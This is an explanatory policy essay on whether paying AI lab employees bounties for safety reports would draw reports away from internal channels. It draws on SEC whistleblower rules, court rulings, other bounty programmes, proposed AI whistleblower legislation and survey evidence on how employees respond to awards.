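# Whether paying AI lab employees for safety reports undercuts internal reporting and invites weak claims

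## What a whistleblower bounty is and what AI employees have now

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports an organisation's wrongdoing to somebody with the power to act on it. A whistleblower bounty, or award, is money that an authority pays to a whistleblower whose report leads to a defined result. The result is usually a sanction, meaning a fine or other sum the authority makes the wrongdoer pay, and the award is usually a share of that sum. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, runs the best-known programme. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012. Some researchers now want a similar programme for employees of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, so that engineers and safety staff who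 see a lab break safety rules have a financial reason to report it.

Internal reporting means raising a concern with a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board of one's own company. External reporting means taking it to a regulator, another public authority or a legislator. The law often allows employees to report externally without first reporting internally, though companies understandably dislike being bypassed. Some programmes make it easier to report internally first by offering a look-back period, a set time after an internal report during which a report to the regulator counts as made on the date of the internal report.

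### Protection and payment

Most whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against people who report wrongdoing and compensate those people if their employers do so anyway, but don't pay for the report itself. A bounty programme pays for a report that leads to a fine. Suppose an evaluator tells a regulator that her company skipped a legally required safety test. If the company fires her, a protection statute can restore her job and lost wages, generally even if the regulator never proves a violation, as long as she reasonably believed there was one. If the company doesn't retaliate, she gets nothing under that statute. Under a bounty programme, she receives a share of any fine the regulator collects, but no award if the regulator closes the case without one, whatever harm she has suffered for reporting.

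Proposals for AI usually start from the formula in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed in 2010. If the SEC or a court orders sanctions of more than $1 million in an SEC enforcement action, the agency pays the person whose original information led to the action between 10 and 30% of the money collected. A $20 million penalty, paid in full, yields an award of between $2 million and $6 million, but the same penalty against a bankrupt firm may yield nothing. If several people qualify, they share that percentage. The awards come from a fund financed by violators' penalties, so the programme takes no money from the investors whom the fraud harmed.

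A second American model is the qui tam lawsuit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of what the government recovers. The False Claims Act allows these suits for fraud against the federal government. An AI lab employee can already use either route if the facts fit. A lab that deceives its investors may commit securities fraud, and a lab that cheats a federal customer may face a qui tam suit. But both routes depend on deception about money or contracts, and an employee who worries that a model is dangerous may have no such deception to report.

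### The law for AI employees in December 2026

The push for AI-specific law began with a dispute about exit contracts. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI was pressuring departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They objected that ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Bullock and Arnold identify the same limit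 in California's general whistleblower statute, the most important existing protection for staff at the leading labs.

California addressed part of the complaint in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compares the statute with its proposed federal counterpart, finds it narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most of a lab's engineers. It also protects only disclosures about breaches of the act itself or about a danger arising from "catastrophic risk". That term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as expert help with a biological weapon.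 Within those limits, the law bars retaliation and companies cannot use nondisclosure agreements to get around it, but Gantt describes no award for employees who report.

In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act rely on the general Whistleblowing Directive, which covers reporting channels and protection from reprisals. Under the directive, the body that receives a report must acknowledge it within 7 days and give substantive feedback within 3 months. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, present these deadlines as a model for American legislators because they think potential whistleblowers are kept silent mainly by the belief that nobody will act. The EU AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for the largest models, has also opened a reporting channel specifically for AI.

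The main US federal proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let somebody, including a foreign government, steal a state-of-the-art system. Reports of these vulnerabilities will often contain technical information that could help someone cause harm or steal a model.

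The bill protects a report to a supervisor as fully as a report to a regulator or a member of Congress, so it doesn't favor either channel. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court, with a jury, if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill provides no award for the report itself. A researcher on $300,000 a year who won reinstatement twelve months after her dismissal would collect $600,000 plus interest and costs, while a colleague who reported the same violation and kept his job would collect nothing.

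The bill has supporters but has made little progress. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office has publicised a letter from 22 groups urging the committee with jurisdiction to take it up. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November and offers no financial incentive, according to Legal 500's legal commentary *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

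The proposal could also pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered an amendment to that bill. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to the proposal's and consider it the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents at the end of November.

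The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal duties that a company could breach and an employee could report, which a bounty programme needs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The bill's opening sections, which contain the definitions, the rulemaking powers and the duty to publish a risk plan, include no award. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists model cards, audits, incident reporting and ongoing assessments among the requirements. It mentions neither awards nor whistleblowers,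 although the longer discussion draft from which the bill came included whistleblower protections.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Trahan's office said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, which could affect SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress may well write the version that counts.

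Payment for tips entered the congressional debate about AI through chip exports rather than safety. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, would pay people who report chip smuggling. Chip controls have since received unusual attention, after reports that a major Nvidia customer had ties to Chinese intelligence. Yet Lau and colleagues trace the chip language that lawmakers were circulating for the defence bill in November to the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE Acts, not to the Rounds–Warner bill.

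The people who advise AI whistleblowers are not asking for awards either, at least in their main statement of what good law should contain. Ganz and Koch wrote their guide of July 2026 for a policy think tank and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies find legal and financial support. Its recommendations cover seven areas: which disclosures to protect, whom to protect, what conduct to forbid, reporting channels, remedies, notices to employees, and the duties of the agencies that receive reports. None of them includes a bounty, though Ganz and Koch do not argue against one. The closest they come is suggesting that fines for retaliation go to the person who suffered it, as they do in California, but this would compensate the person for an injury, not reward them for reporting.

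Their priorities follow from the ways a lab can hurt an employee. Equity makes up a large part of pay at these companies (44 to 57% for engineers at Anthropic, on self-reported figures), and it is unclear under existing statutes whether a dismissed whistleblower can recover it. Many staff hold work visas that depend on the employer. The guide also recommends that legislators protect duty speech, which means raising risks as part of one's assigned job. Evaluators do this daily, as do red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. Without explicit protection, an employer can argue that such a person was only doing their job and so was not a whistleblower. A bounty programme would face the same ambiguity, because it would have to decide whether to pay people for finding problems they are already paid to find.

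Ganz and Koch add that having an agency with the power to act on whistleblowers' disclosures matters at least as much as protections do. Bounties depend even more on such an agency, because an award paid as a share of a fine requires a law, a breach of it and an authority that can collect the fine. A protection statute can help even an employee who reports a danger that no law forbids.

### The recommendation to pay

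In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose an office for the whole AI industry that would receive and investigate reports, protect whistleblowers, and pay them a percentage of any resulting sanction. They start from the SEC's range of 10 to 30% but would go higher for AI unless the sanctions were large enough to make up the difference, since a whistleblower at a leading lab may be giving up an exceptionally well-paid career. Under their proposal, sanctions must exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, and the award must be smaller than the sanction. If the award were larger, an employee and a company could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the award and split the difference.

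They caution that auditors and others who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing might deserve a smaller bounty than an ordinary employee. They also warn that if legislators introduced a very generous programme all at once, companies could become more opposed to other regulation, for instance because they would have a reason to resist audits.

Beri and Baker gathered evidence on 30 cases, which they drew at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The lists came from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and Wikipedia, which they used only for names. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and press reports on each case, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the steps of the report and the apparent motives. They left a field empty when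 the sources were thin. They also compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for whistleblowers' temptation to describe themselves as selfless.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample of 30 is small and contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded. It therefore cannot show what separates these whistleblowers from people who failed or kept silent, and the cases' fame probably explains why just 4 of the 30 sought anonymity. Beri and Baker partly compensate by following each case from first report to last and noting what they could about colleagues who knew and stayed quiet. The sample is also limited as a guide to AI labs, because 43% of the cases involved government bodies and the most recent predates the OpenAI dispute by several years.

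The cases support protecting whistleblowers more strongly than paying them. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information), and four received death threats. Money was a motive in 8 of the 30 cases and could have been the sole motive in only one, the analyst Harry Markopolos's reports on Bernard Madoff's fraud. Beri and Baker reply that this is little evidence about awards, because only four people in the sample used a procedure that could have paid them. That is fair, but for the same reason the sample cannot show that awards work. Their recommendation therefore rests mostly on other people's research, namely economic models, a 2023 review of experiments which found that payment makes people more likely to report, and the SEC's record.

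Beri and Baker also address two worries about paying whistleblowers. The first is false tips, which are one kind of weak report. A report can be weak because the reporter knows it is false, is honestly mistaken, gives too little detail to check, or describes something true but unimportant. (The SEC uses "frivolous claim" for something else, a claim for an award with no plausible link between the claimant's tip and the case.) Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because a company that expects fines whether or not it complies has less reason to comply. An office that sorts tips well can therefore handle many false ones without much harm to compliance, but this argument leaves out the work of sorting them. The second worry is crowding out, in which offering money for an act weakens the moral motive for doing it. It matters here because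 at least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample appeared to act partly on moral grounds. Beri and Baker concede that the experiments conflict, but judge that the benefits of payment outweigh its drawbacks.

### Four objections

An employee who stands to gain from a regulator's fine may take a concern straight to the regulator, so the company loses the chance to fix the fault early. Money may also attract more weak reports, including some from people who want the award or hold a grudge, and an authority with few AI specialists could struggle to tell them from the serious ones. Because claimants have to show that a violation happened, those seeking an award may give officials and lawyers hazardous information that is stored less securely than it was at the lab. Researchers may also stop voicing doubts in meetings if they know a colleague could earn millions by reporting those doubts.

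## How existing bounty programmes treat internal reporting

When Congress created the SEC's bounty programme in July 2010, it did not require employees to tell their company before telling the agency. Whether the SEC should add that requirement became one of the most disputed questions about the programme's rules. In its proposal that November, the SEC (2010) acknowledged that awards might make companies' own compliance, legal and audit processes less effective. It left the requirement out but invited comments, and received more than 240 letters and about 1,300 form letters on the proposal.

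Legislators still start from the SEC's programme, which came out of this argument. According to *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), a review of whistleblower law by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the bill to pay people who report AI chip smuggling is modelled on the SEC's programme.

### The dispute of 2010 and 2011

Business groups wanted the SEC to pay only people who had first used their company's own channels. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010) pointed out that the smallest possible award was $100,000 (10% of a $1 million sanction), about twice the median household income. It argued that even a loyal employee would struggle to resist an award that large.

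The Chamber's best argument was that a compliance office can often act sooner than the SEC, which has many other responsibilities, and can clear up misunderstandings easily. An employee who misreads an accounting entry may get an explanation from the compliance office, but reporting the same mistake to the SEC could start an investigation. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2010), which represents in-house lawyers, wanted employees to use whatever procedures their company had, however informal, because otherwise a small firm might first hear of a problem from the SEC.

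The Chamber's figures are less convincing. It cited a hotline operator's data on about 117,000 reports in 2009. Companies investigated 73% of them, and 40% of those investigations led to action. The Chamber compared this favourably with the Justice Department, which had chosen to pursue only about 26% of qui tam cases. But by the Chamber's own account roughly half of internal reports concern personnel matters, and a company that acts on those may still protect a dishonest chief executive. The Chamber also cited a survey of financial whistleblowing between 1989 and 2004, in which the accused companies' shares fell by almost 3% relative to the market in the five days around the news. That figure is an average over all the allegations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unfounded ones.

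The Chamber conceded that employees should go straight to the SEC when internal systems are "nonexistent or illusory". Whistleblower advocates based their argument on such companies. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2010) argued that a duty to report internally would do the most damage when senior managers were implicated, and cited fraud examiners' finding that internal controls are worse at catching people at the top. An employee who must report to subordinates of the wrongdoers risks retaliation and gives the wrongdoers time to hide the evidence.

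Advocates also doubted that the requirement was necessary. The National Whistleblower Center (2019), an advocacy group, has always held that the law should protect employees however they choose to report. According to the Daily Journal's *Whistle While You Work*, the Center reviewed False Claims Act cases from 2007 to 2010 and told the SEC in a letter that 89.7% of the employees who sued had first raised the matter internally, although they were not required to. The SEC was wary of this figure because the two programmes may attract different people, since a False Claims Act suit requires a detailed complaint in federal court and an SEC tip requires only a form.

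### Why the SEC refused the condition

In its final rules, the SEC (2011) declined to make internal reporting a condition of an award. This was mainly because it believed that a significant number of employees would report to the agency for the chance of an award, but would tell nobody if they also had to tell their employer. In those cases, even the companies that had asked for the condition would not learn of the violation. The SEC relied on academic work and on letters from groups and lawyers who work with whistleblowers, and could not say how many such employees there were. The business groups gave no estimate of how many internal reports they stood to lose.

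The SEC also wanted to investigate before the suspects knew. A company that learns of a complaint can destroy documents or pressure witnesses, and if its compliance office is ineffective, a compulsory internal report only delays the investigation while investors lose more money. An anonymous hotline doesn't fully protect the reporter, because the content of a tip can identify its author when few people had access to the information. AI labs are likely to have this problem often. Perhaps a dozen people have seen the test results for an unreleased model, so the company would have few people to suspect if it received an anonymous note about those results.

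Another argument was that when employees can choose where to report, a company that wants to hear from them first has to convince them that it will take their information seriously and not retaliate. The company would have less reason to improve if the law required every report to go to it anyway.

Finally, the SEC thought the condition would conflict with the statute. Congress had written the programme to lower the barriers to reporting, and the established Justice Department and tax programmes had no such condition. Senator Chuck Grassley, now the sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was among those who raised this objection with the SEC, writing that the condition would be "at odds with the law Congress wrote".

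The SEC considered two compromises. The first would have required employees to report to the company and the SEC at the same time, which would still have deterred anyone afraid of the company. The second would have required them to tell the SEC first and then the company within a set period, unless SEC staff excused them. Staff would have had to judge within a few weeks whether an employee faced retaliation, whether the company might cover up the violation and whether its compliance office was effective. The SEC said it could not make such judgments reliably in that time. A new AI regulator with few specialists would find them at least as hard.

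Commissioner Troy Paredes dissented because he thought the rules did too little to preserve the role of corporate compliance programmes, Mondaq reported. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, defended the rules by saying that the whistleblower "is in the best position to know which route is best", according to WilmerHale's *SEC Approves Sweeping Whistleblower Bounty Regime*. Her defence is strongest for employees who know the company well, since a new hire may not know whether the hotline works.

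### The incentives the SEC chose instead

The SEC tried to make internal reporting financially attractive. Its first measure is the look-back period, which it lengthened from the proposed 90 days to 120 after almost every commenter on the point asked for more time. Some wanted 180 days or longer, but the SEC did not want to wait that long for information about continuing violations.

Suppose an engineer tells her AI company's compliance hotline on 1 March 2027 that the company is giving investors false safety-test results. On 20 April a colleague reports the same thing to the SEC, which opens an investigation. The engineer files her own report with the SEC on 15 June, within the 120 days allowed after an internal report. The SEC dates her report to 1 March, ahead of her colleague's, provided that her information was specific and credible enough to have started an investigation. The colleague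 can still earn a share of any award if his information contributed significantly to the case. If the engineer files after the 120 days end on 29 June, she loses the earlier date and has to show that she contributed significantly to an investigation already under way.

The second device gives an employee credit for what the company discloses. Suppose the engineer knew of one false result, and the company's lawyers investigate her complaint, find nine more and send all ten to the SEC. The SEC treats her as the source of all ten, even if her own tip contained too little to start a case. She can therefore earn an award through either the SEC's investigation or the company's. The SEC expected this to appeal most to people who doubted that their evidence would interest the agency.

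But the engineer must still file with the SEC within the 120 days. The agency denies awards to people who never submitted their information to it, so an employee who reports only to the company gets nothing. The 120 days start only if she uses the company's whistleblower, legal or compliance procedures, and a report to her supervisor counts only if those procedures allow it. If the company has no such procedures, a report to its lawyers, senior managers or directors is enough. The SEC recommends keeping emails as proof. Under a similar rule at an AI lab, a researcher who objected in a project meeting or recorded a failure in a test report might learn months later that the look-back period had never started.

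The third device is the size of the award, which ranges from 10 to 30% of the sanctions collected. The SEC may pay more to a whistleblower who took part in the company's internal reporting system, and less to one who deliberately interfered with it. Someone who simply bypassed the system can still receive the full 30%. Internal reporting has also had less effect on awards since December 2020, when amended rules created a presumption in favour of 30% if the SEC expects the maximum award to be no more than $5 million (collected sanctions of up to roughly $16.7 million) and no negative factor applies. In such cases, a sole claimant who went straight to the SEC will usually get the same percentage as one who went to the company first, although internal reporting can still matter when several claimants divide an award.

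According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 48 people received awards that year. The agency reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It reduced none for interference with internal reporting systems. We can infer little from this about whistleblowers bypassing those systems, since the penalty applies only to people who dealt with them and undermined them.

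These devices only partly answer the Chamber's objection that employees might bypass the company to get a larger award. Companies that report themselves often face smaller sanctions, and the award is a percentage of the sanction. The SEC replied that its staff might contact the company anyway, and that it could raise the percentage if internal reporting had led to a smaller sanction. But a higher percentage may not make up the difference. An award of 20% of a $10 million sanction is $2 million. If the company's self-report halves the sanction, even the maximum award of 30% is only $1.5 million.

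The SEC's first reply matters more to companies, because they may still be involved when an employee goes straight to the SEC. In appropriate cases, SEC staff tell the company what the complaint alleges, without identifying the whistleblower, and let it investigate and report back. When deciding whether to do this, staff may consider how senior the suspects are and what the SEC knows of the company's compliance record. An AI regulator could also pass allegations to the company when a fault needed quick repair and the company's managers were not under suspicion.

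### Officers, auditors and compliance staff

A compliance officer hears about violations because the company pays her to deal with them. If she could sell the same information to the SEC, she would have a reason to file before the company had finished investigating, and colleagues would have a reason not to confide in her. The SEC called this "front running" and restricted awards to four groups:

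- officers, directors, trustees and partners, for allegations that somebody brought to them or information they learned through the company's processes for handling violations
- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, and outside firms that do this work
- firms that the company hires to investigate possible violations
- public accountants, for violations by a client that they learn of through audits and other work that securities law requires.

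The restriction also applies to people who get the information from someone who is barred. If an officer passes a complaint to his assistant, the assistant can't claim an award for it while the officer is barred, unless the violation involves the officer himself. An employee who learns of a fraud only because the company's investigators interview her can't present it as her own knowledge.

Advocates objected that the people the SEC proposed to exclude from awards are often those who know most about misconduct. The SEC partly agreed and narrowed the exclusion, which would originally have covered every supervisor. An officer who personally discovers that other senior managers are committing fraud may claim an award under the usual rules.

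Three exceptions let restricted staff claim as well. The first applies when they reasonably believe a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. In most cases, the SEC expects them to show that managers knew the conduct was imminent and were not stopping it. The second applies when they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, for instance by destroying documents. The third applies 120 days after they told their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If those people already knew, the period starts when the employee learned of the matter. An officer who receives a complaint and tells no one can't qualify for an award just by waiting 120 days.

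A similar exclusion at an AI lab could cover a much larger share of the staff. It would clearly cover a compliance officer, and a head of safety who is a company officer and learns of a danger from staff. Evaluators and red-teamers are harder to classify. If the law required a lab to test its models and follow a published risk plan, as the FRONTIER Act would, the lab could argue that these employees' main duty was to check compliance. The rule for hired firms would cover outside evaluators and the act's independent auditors. If evaluators were barred, the derivative rule could also bar an engineer who knew of a dangerous result only because an evaluator had told her.

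California's SB 53 protects only staff who work on risk, and a bounty programme that copied the SEC's exclusion could refuse awards to those same people. Ordinary engineers could claim an award but would not have SB 53's protection if the lab fired them for reporting.

Legislators could narrow the exclusion by distinguishing a fault in a model from a lab's misconduct. An evaluator's job is to find that a model can, say, help somebody make a weapon, but usually not to discover that executives hid the finding from a regulator. A programme could deny her an award for the test result and still pay her for evidence of the concealment. Alternatively, it could offer the smaller bounty that Beri and Baker suggest for auditors. Either way, a safety programme would need different exceptions from the SEC's. The SEC's first exception covers financial harm, so a safety version would have to cover injury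 to the public. The 120-day wait may also be too long when a lab is about to release a model.

### How *Digital Realty v. Somers* pushed reporters outward

The SEC designed its incentives on the assumption that Dodd-Frank protected internal reporters from retaliation. In its 2011 rules, it told employees who reported internally that they would be protected. In a later interpretation, it called the statute ambiguous and read it to cover reports to people outside the agency. The National Whistleblower Center helped draft the retaliation provisions of Dodd-Frank and the earlier Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and says it did so to make sure they covered employees who reported internally.

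In February 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee who reports only internally cannot sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank, because the act defines a whistleblower as somebody who provides information to the SEC. Digital Realty, which owns data centres, had dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The agency changed its rules to match in 2020, and an employee must now report to it in writing before the retaliation happens to be able to sue under the act.

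Sarbanes-Oxley still protects employees who report fraud internally at listed companies, but its remedies are weaker than Dodd-Frank's. An employee has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can recover her lost pay. Dodd-Frank allows at least six years to sue, direct access to federal court and twice the lost pay. Someone who reports only to a privately held lab may have no protection under either law.

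The ruling therefore discourages employees from using the look-back period. The engineer who called her company's hotline on 1 March could wait until 29 June to write to the SEC and still be treated, for the purposes of an award, as having reported on 1 March. But if the company fired her on 10 April, before she had written to the SEC, she would have no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank. A careful lawyer would now tell her to file with the SEC before calling the hotline, or on the same day. She could still report internally and earn credit for it, but the company would lose the chance to deal with the problem before the regulator heard of it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would avoid this problem for the violations it covers, because it protects internal reports too.

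### Programmes for vehicle safety and corporate crime

In December 2015, Congress created a bounty programme for vehicle safety that included much of what business groups had wanted from the SEC. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can pay employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships on the same scale as the SEC. If the company has an internal channel that protects employees from retaliation, whistleblowers must generally use it or try to. They are excused if they reasonably believed that an internal report would lead to retaliation, or that the company already knew of the problem or was investigating it. The agency paid a former Hyundai engineer more than $24 million in 2021, before it had finished writing its rules, which took effect in January 2025. Only Congress can remove the internal reporting requirement, because it is in the statute.

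These exceptions answer much of POGO's objection, but the employee still has to decide whether her fear is reasonable before she reports, and the agency may disagree when she claims the award years later. For AI labs, the condition would be less demanding than it looks. SB 53 already requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the investigation, so most of the leading labs should have some internal channel. Evaluators routinely send their findings to the company as part of their work, so they could often say truthfully that the company already knew. The condition would mainly affect engineers and others who came across a problem by accident.

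The Justice Department's pilot of August 2024 directs more of its incentives at the company. The department pays whistleblowers part of the assets that offenders forfeit in certain corporate crime cases. A company that receives an internal complaint can earn a presumption that prosecutors will decline to charge it. To do so, it must report the misconduct as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after receiving the complaint, and meet the policy's other requirements. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, the presumption is available even if the whistleblower reaches the department first. This gives companies a strong reason to want internal complaints, because only a company that has received one gets the 120 days.

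Debevoise nevertheless expects the pilot to draw some employees away from internal channels. The department pays only for information it doesn't already have, so an employee may worry that the company will use her complaint to report the matter first. The pilot's guidance reduces this risk by giving employees who report internally their own 120 days to report to the department and remain eligible. Companies still have to act quickly, and Debevoise advises them to consider whether their investigations are fast enough. In March 2026, the firm described the pilot as active but reported that the administration had reduced enforcement and put less emphasis on awards. The department planned to run the pilot for three years, until August 2027.

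An AI regulator could similarly reduce the sanction for any lab that reported and fixed a breach soon after an employee complained. This would reward managers for acting on complaints. But it would also reduce the employee's award, which would revive the Chamber's worry that employees will bypass internal reporting. The law could prevent this by basing the award on the full sanction, before the discount.

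## Whether bounties draw reports away from internal channels

Business groups told the SEC in 2010 that employees would stop using company hotlines once the agency paid for tips. After more than a decade of awards, the evidence is still thin, partly because the most quoted figure can't show whether awards reduce internal reporting.

A bounty draws reports away from companies only if they receive fewer internal reports than they would have without it. Suppose an accountant takes evidence of fraud straight to the SEC. If she would otherwise have called the company hotline, the bounty has deprived her employer of an early warning. But if she would otherwise have kept quiet, the SEC has learned of a fraud that would have stayed hidden, and her employer has lost no internal report. The SEC defended its rules partly by predicting that, without a bounty, many employees would tell nobody. Testing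 that prediction requires estimating what whistleblowers would have done if the SEC had offered them nothing.

### The share of award winners who told their company first

Defenders of bounties often point out that most award winners had already complained to their employer. National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty*, written after the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling, put the share at about 85% up to then. NAVEX's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Annual Report to Congress*, a commentary by a company that sells reporting hotlines, put it at just over 75% by 2021. NAVEX adds that the SEC no longer publishes the figure, so the fiscal 2021 report was probably the last to include it.

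The report for fiscal 2025 doesn't give that statistic, and the SEC has also dropped others, including the number of awards to outside analysts. When journalists asked about the shrinking reports, the agency said it publishes the figures it considers most useful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023).

Even an up-to-date figure for the share of SEC whistleblowers who told their company first would not show whether companies were losing reports. For example, 100 employees might report violations to their companies with or without a bounty. Once the SEC starts to pay, 60 of them might also go to the SEC because their companies did nothing, and another 20 employees, who would have stayed silent without the bounty, might go straight to the SEC. Only 60 of the SEC's 80 whistleblowers, or 75%, would have told their company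 first, even though the companies lost no reports.

Suppose instead that the 20 who go straight to the SEC come from the original 100. The other 80 report internally, and 60 of them later go to the SEC. The agency again hears from 80 people, 75% of whom told their company first, but companies have received 80 internal reports rather than 100. The published share is the same whether the bounty reduces internal reports by a fifth or not at all.

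Award winners are also a small and unusual group. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips and made awards to 48 people. Some of its rules raise the share of winners who reported internally first, because compliance staff can often claim an award only after telling the company, and an internal investigation may uncover evidence that helps an employee win one. But if the company fixes the problem and the SEC never brings a case, the employee gets no award and isn't counted, which lowers the share.

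The 85% also included people who had told only a supervisor, so companies could have lost many hotline calls without any change in the figure.

The other familiar percentages have the same weakness, because they leave out employees who went no further after their companies dealt with the complaint. The National Whistleblower Center's 89.7% describes people who went on to sue under the False Claims Act. Beri and Baker looked at famous cases, in which only half of the first reports were internal.

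The rising number of tips to the SEC doesn't prove that employees are bypassing their companies either. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. The most common complaints were about market manipulation and fraudulent investment offerings, which investors and other outsiders can report too. In *Two individuals distorted the SEC Office of the Whistleblower report*, NAVEX describes many internal reporting systems as "generally healthy and trusted". But NAVEX has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and healthy hotlines might have received more reports without the bounty.

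### How employees respond to an award

In theory, a bounty could either reduce or increase internal reporting. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) presents a formal model in which internal reports help a company prevent crime through its own controls, while external reports help a regulator deter crime by threatening sanctions. In the model, internal reporting does not consistently rise or fall as the award grows.

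A larger award has two opposing effects on internal reporting. It makes reporting to the regulator more attractive compared with reporting to the company. But it also makes the company more afraid that an employee it ignores will go to the regulator. The company is then more likely to act on internal reports, which gives employees a better reason to make them.

A simple example, separate from Iwasaki's model, shows why the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose an employee expects an average award of $1 million if she goes to the regulator, but nothing if the company fixes the problem first. If the company ignores her, she can still go to the regulator and expect the same award. Telling the company first costs her $200,000 on average if she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will act. If fear of the regulator raises that chance to 70%, her internal report is much more likely to stop the harm,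 but it costs her $700,000 on average. Her choice depends on how much she cares about stopping the harm quickly. The SEC's rules reduce this cost because an employee who reports internally can also earn an award from what the company then discloses about itself.

Iwasaki later asked people directly how they would choose. The results are less reassuring than the claim in Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated* that his study "statistically disproves" the belief that awards discourage internal reporting.

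In January 2020, 315 American adults completed Iwasaki's online survey and passed its attention checks. They imagined being an assistant manager at a carmaker who discovers that new cars lack a legally required device for reducing harmful emissions, and whose supervisor does nothing. In the scenario, they could tell the compliance department immediately but would need about four weeks to collect enough evidence to persuade the regulator to investigate. Before Iwasaki mentioned any award, 82.5% said they would be likely to report internally.

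He then asked how large an award from the regulator would stop them from telling the company first, if they would lose the award if the company fixed the problem. More than half, 177 of the 315, said they would always tell the company first. But an award of $200,000 would have deterred about 29% of those who would otherwise have reported internally.

Iwasaki also measured how much participants cared about other people's welfare by asking them to divide money between themselves and someone else. Among the more generous, 61.1% would always have told the company first, compared with 45.5% of the more self-interested. People with lower incomes were more easily deterred from telling the company first.

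Iwasaki concludes that the effect is smaller than critics believe and does not justify rejecting awards. That is reasonable, but a company would certainly notice losing 29% of its internal reports. Real awards can also be much larger than $200,000. The SEC's averaged about $1.25 million per person in fiscal 2025, and Iwasaki accepts that a very large sum might tempt even people who said they would always tell the company first.

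The survey could equally have exaggerated the problem. Its participants lost the whole award if the company fixed the fault, with no look-back period or credit for the company's disclosures. The survey also could not measure any improvement companies might make in response to a bounty. It is uncertain how well people can predict their own behaviour in such a case. Iwasaki paid participants 60 cents each for about six minutes' work, and none had a career at stake.

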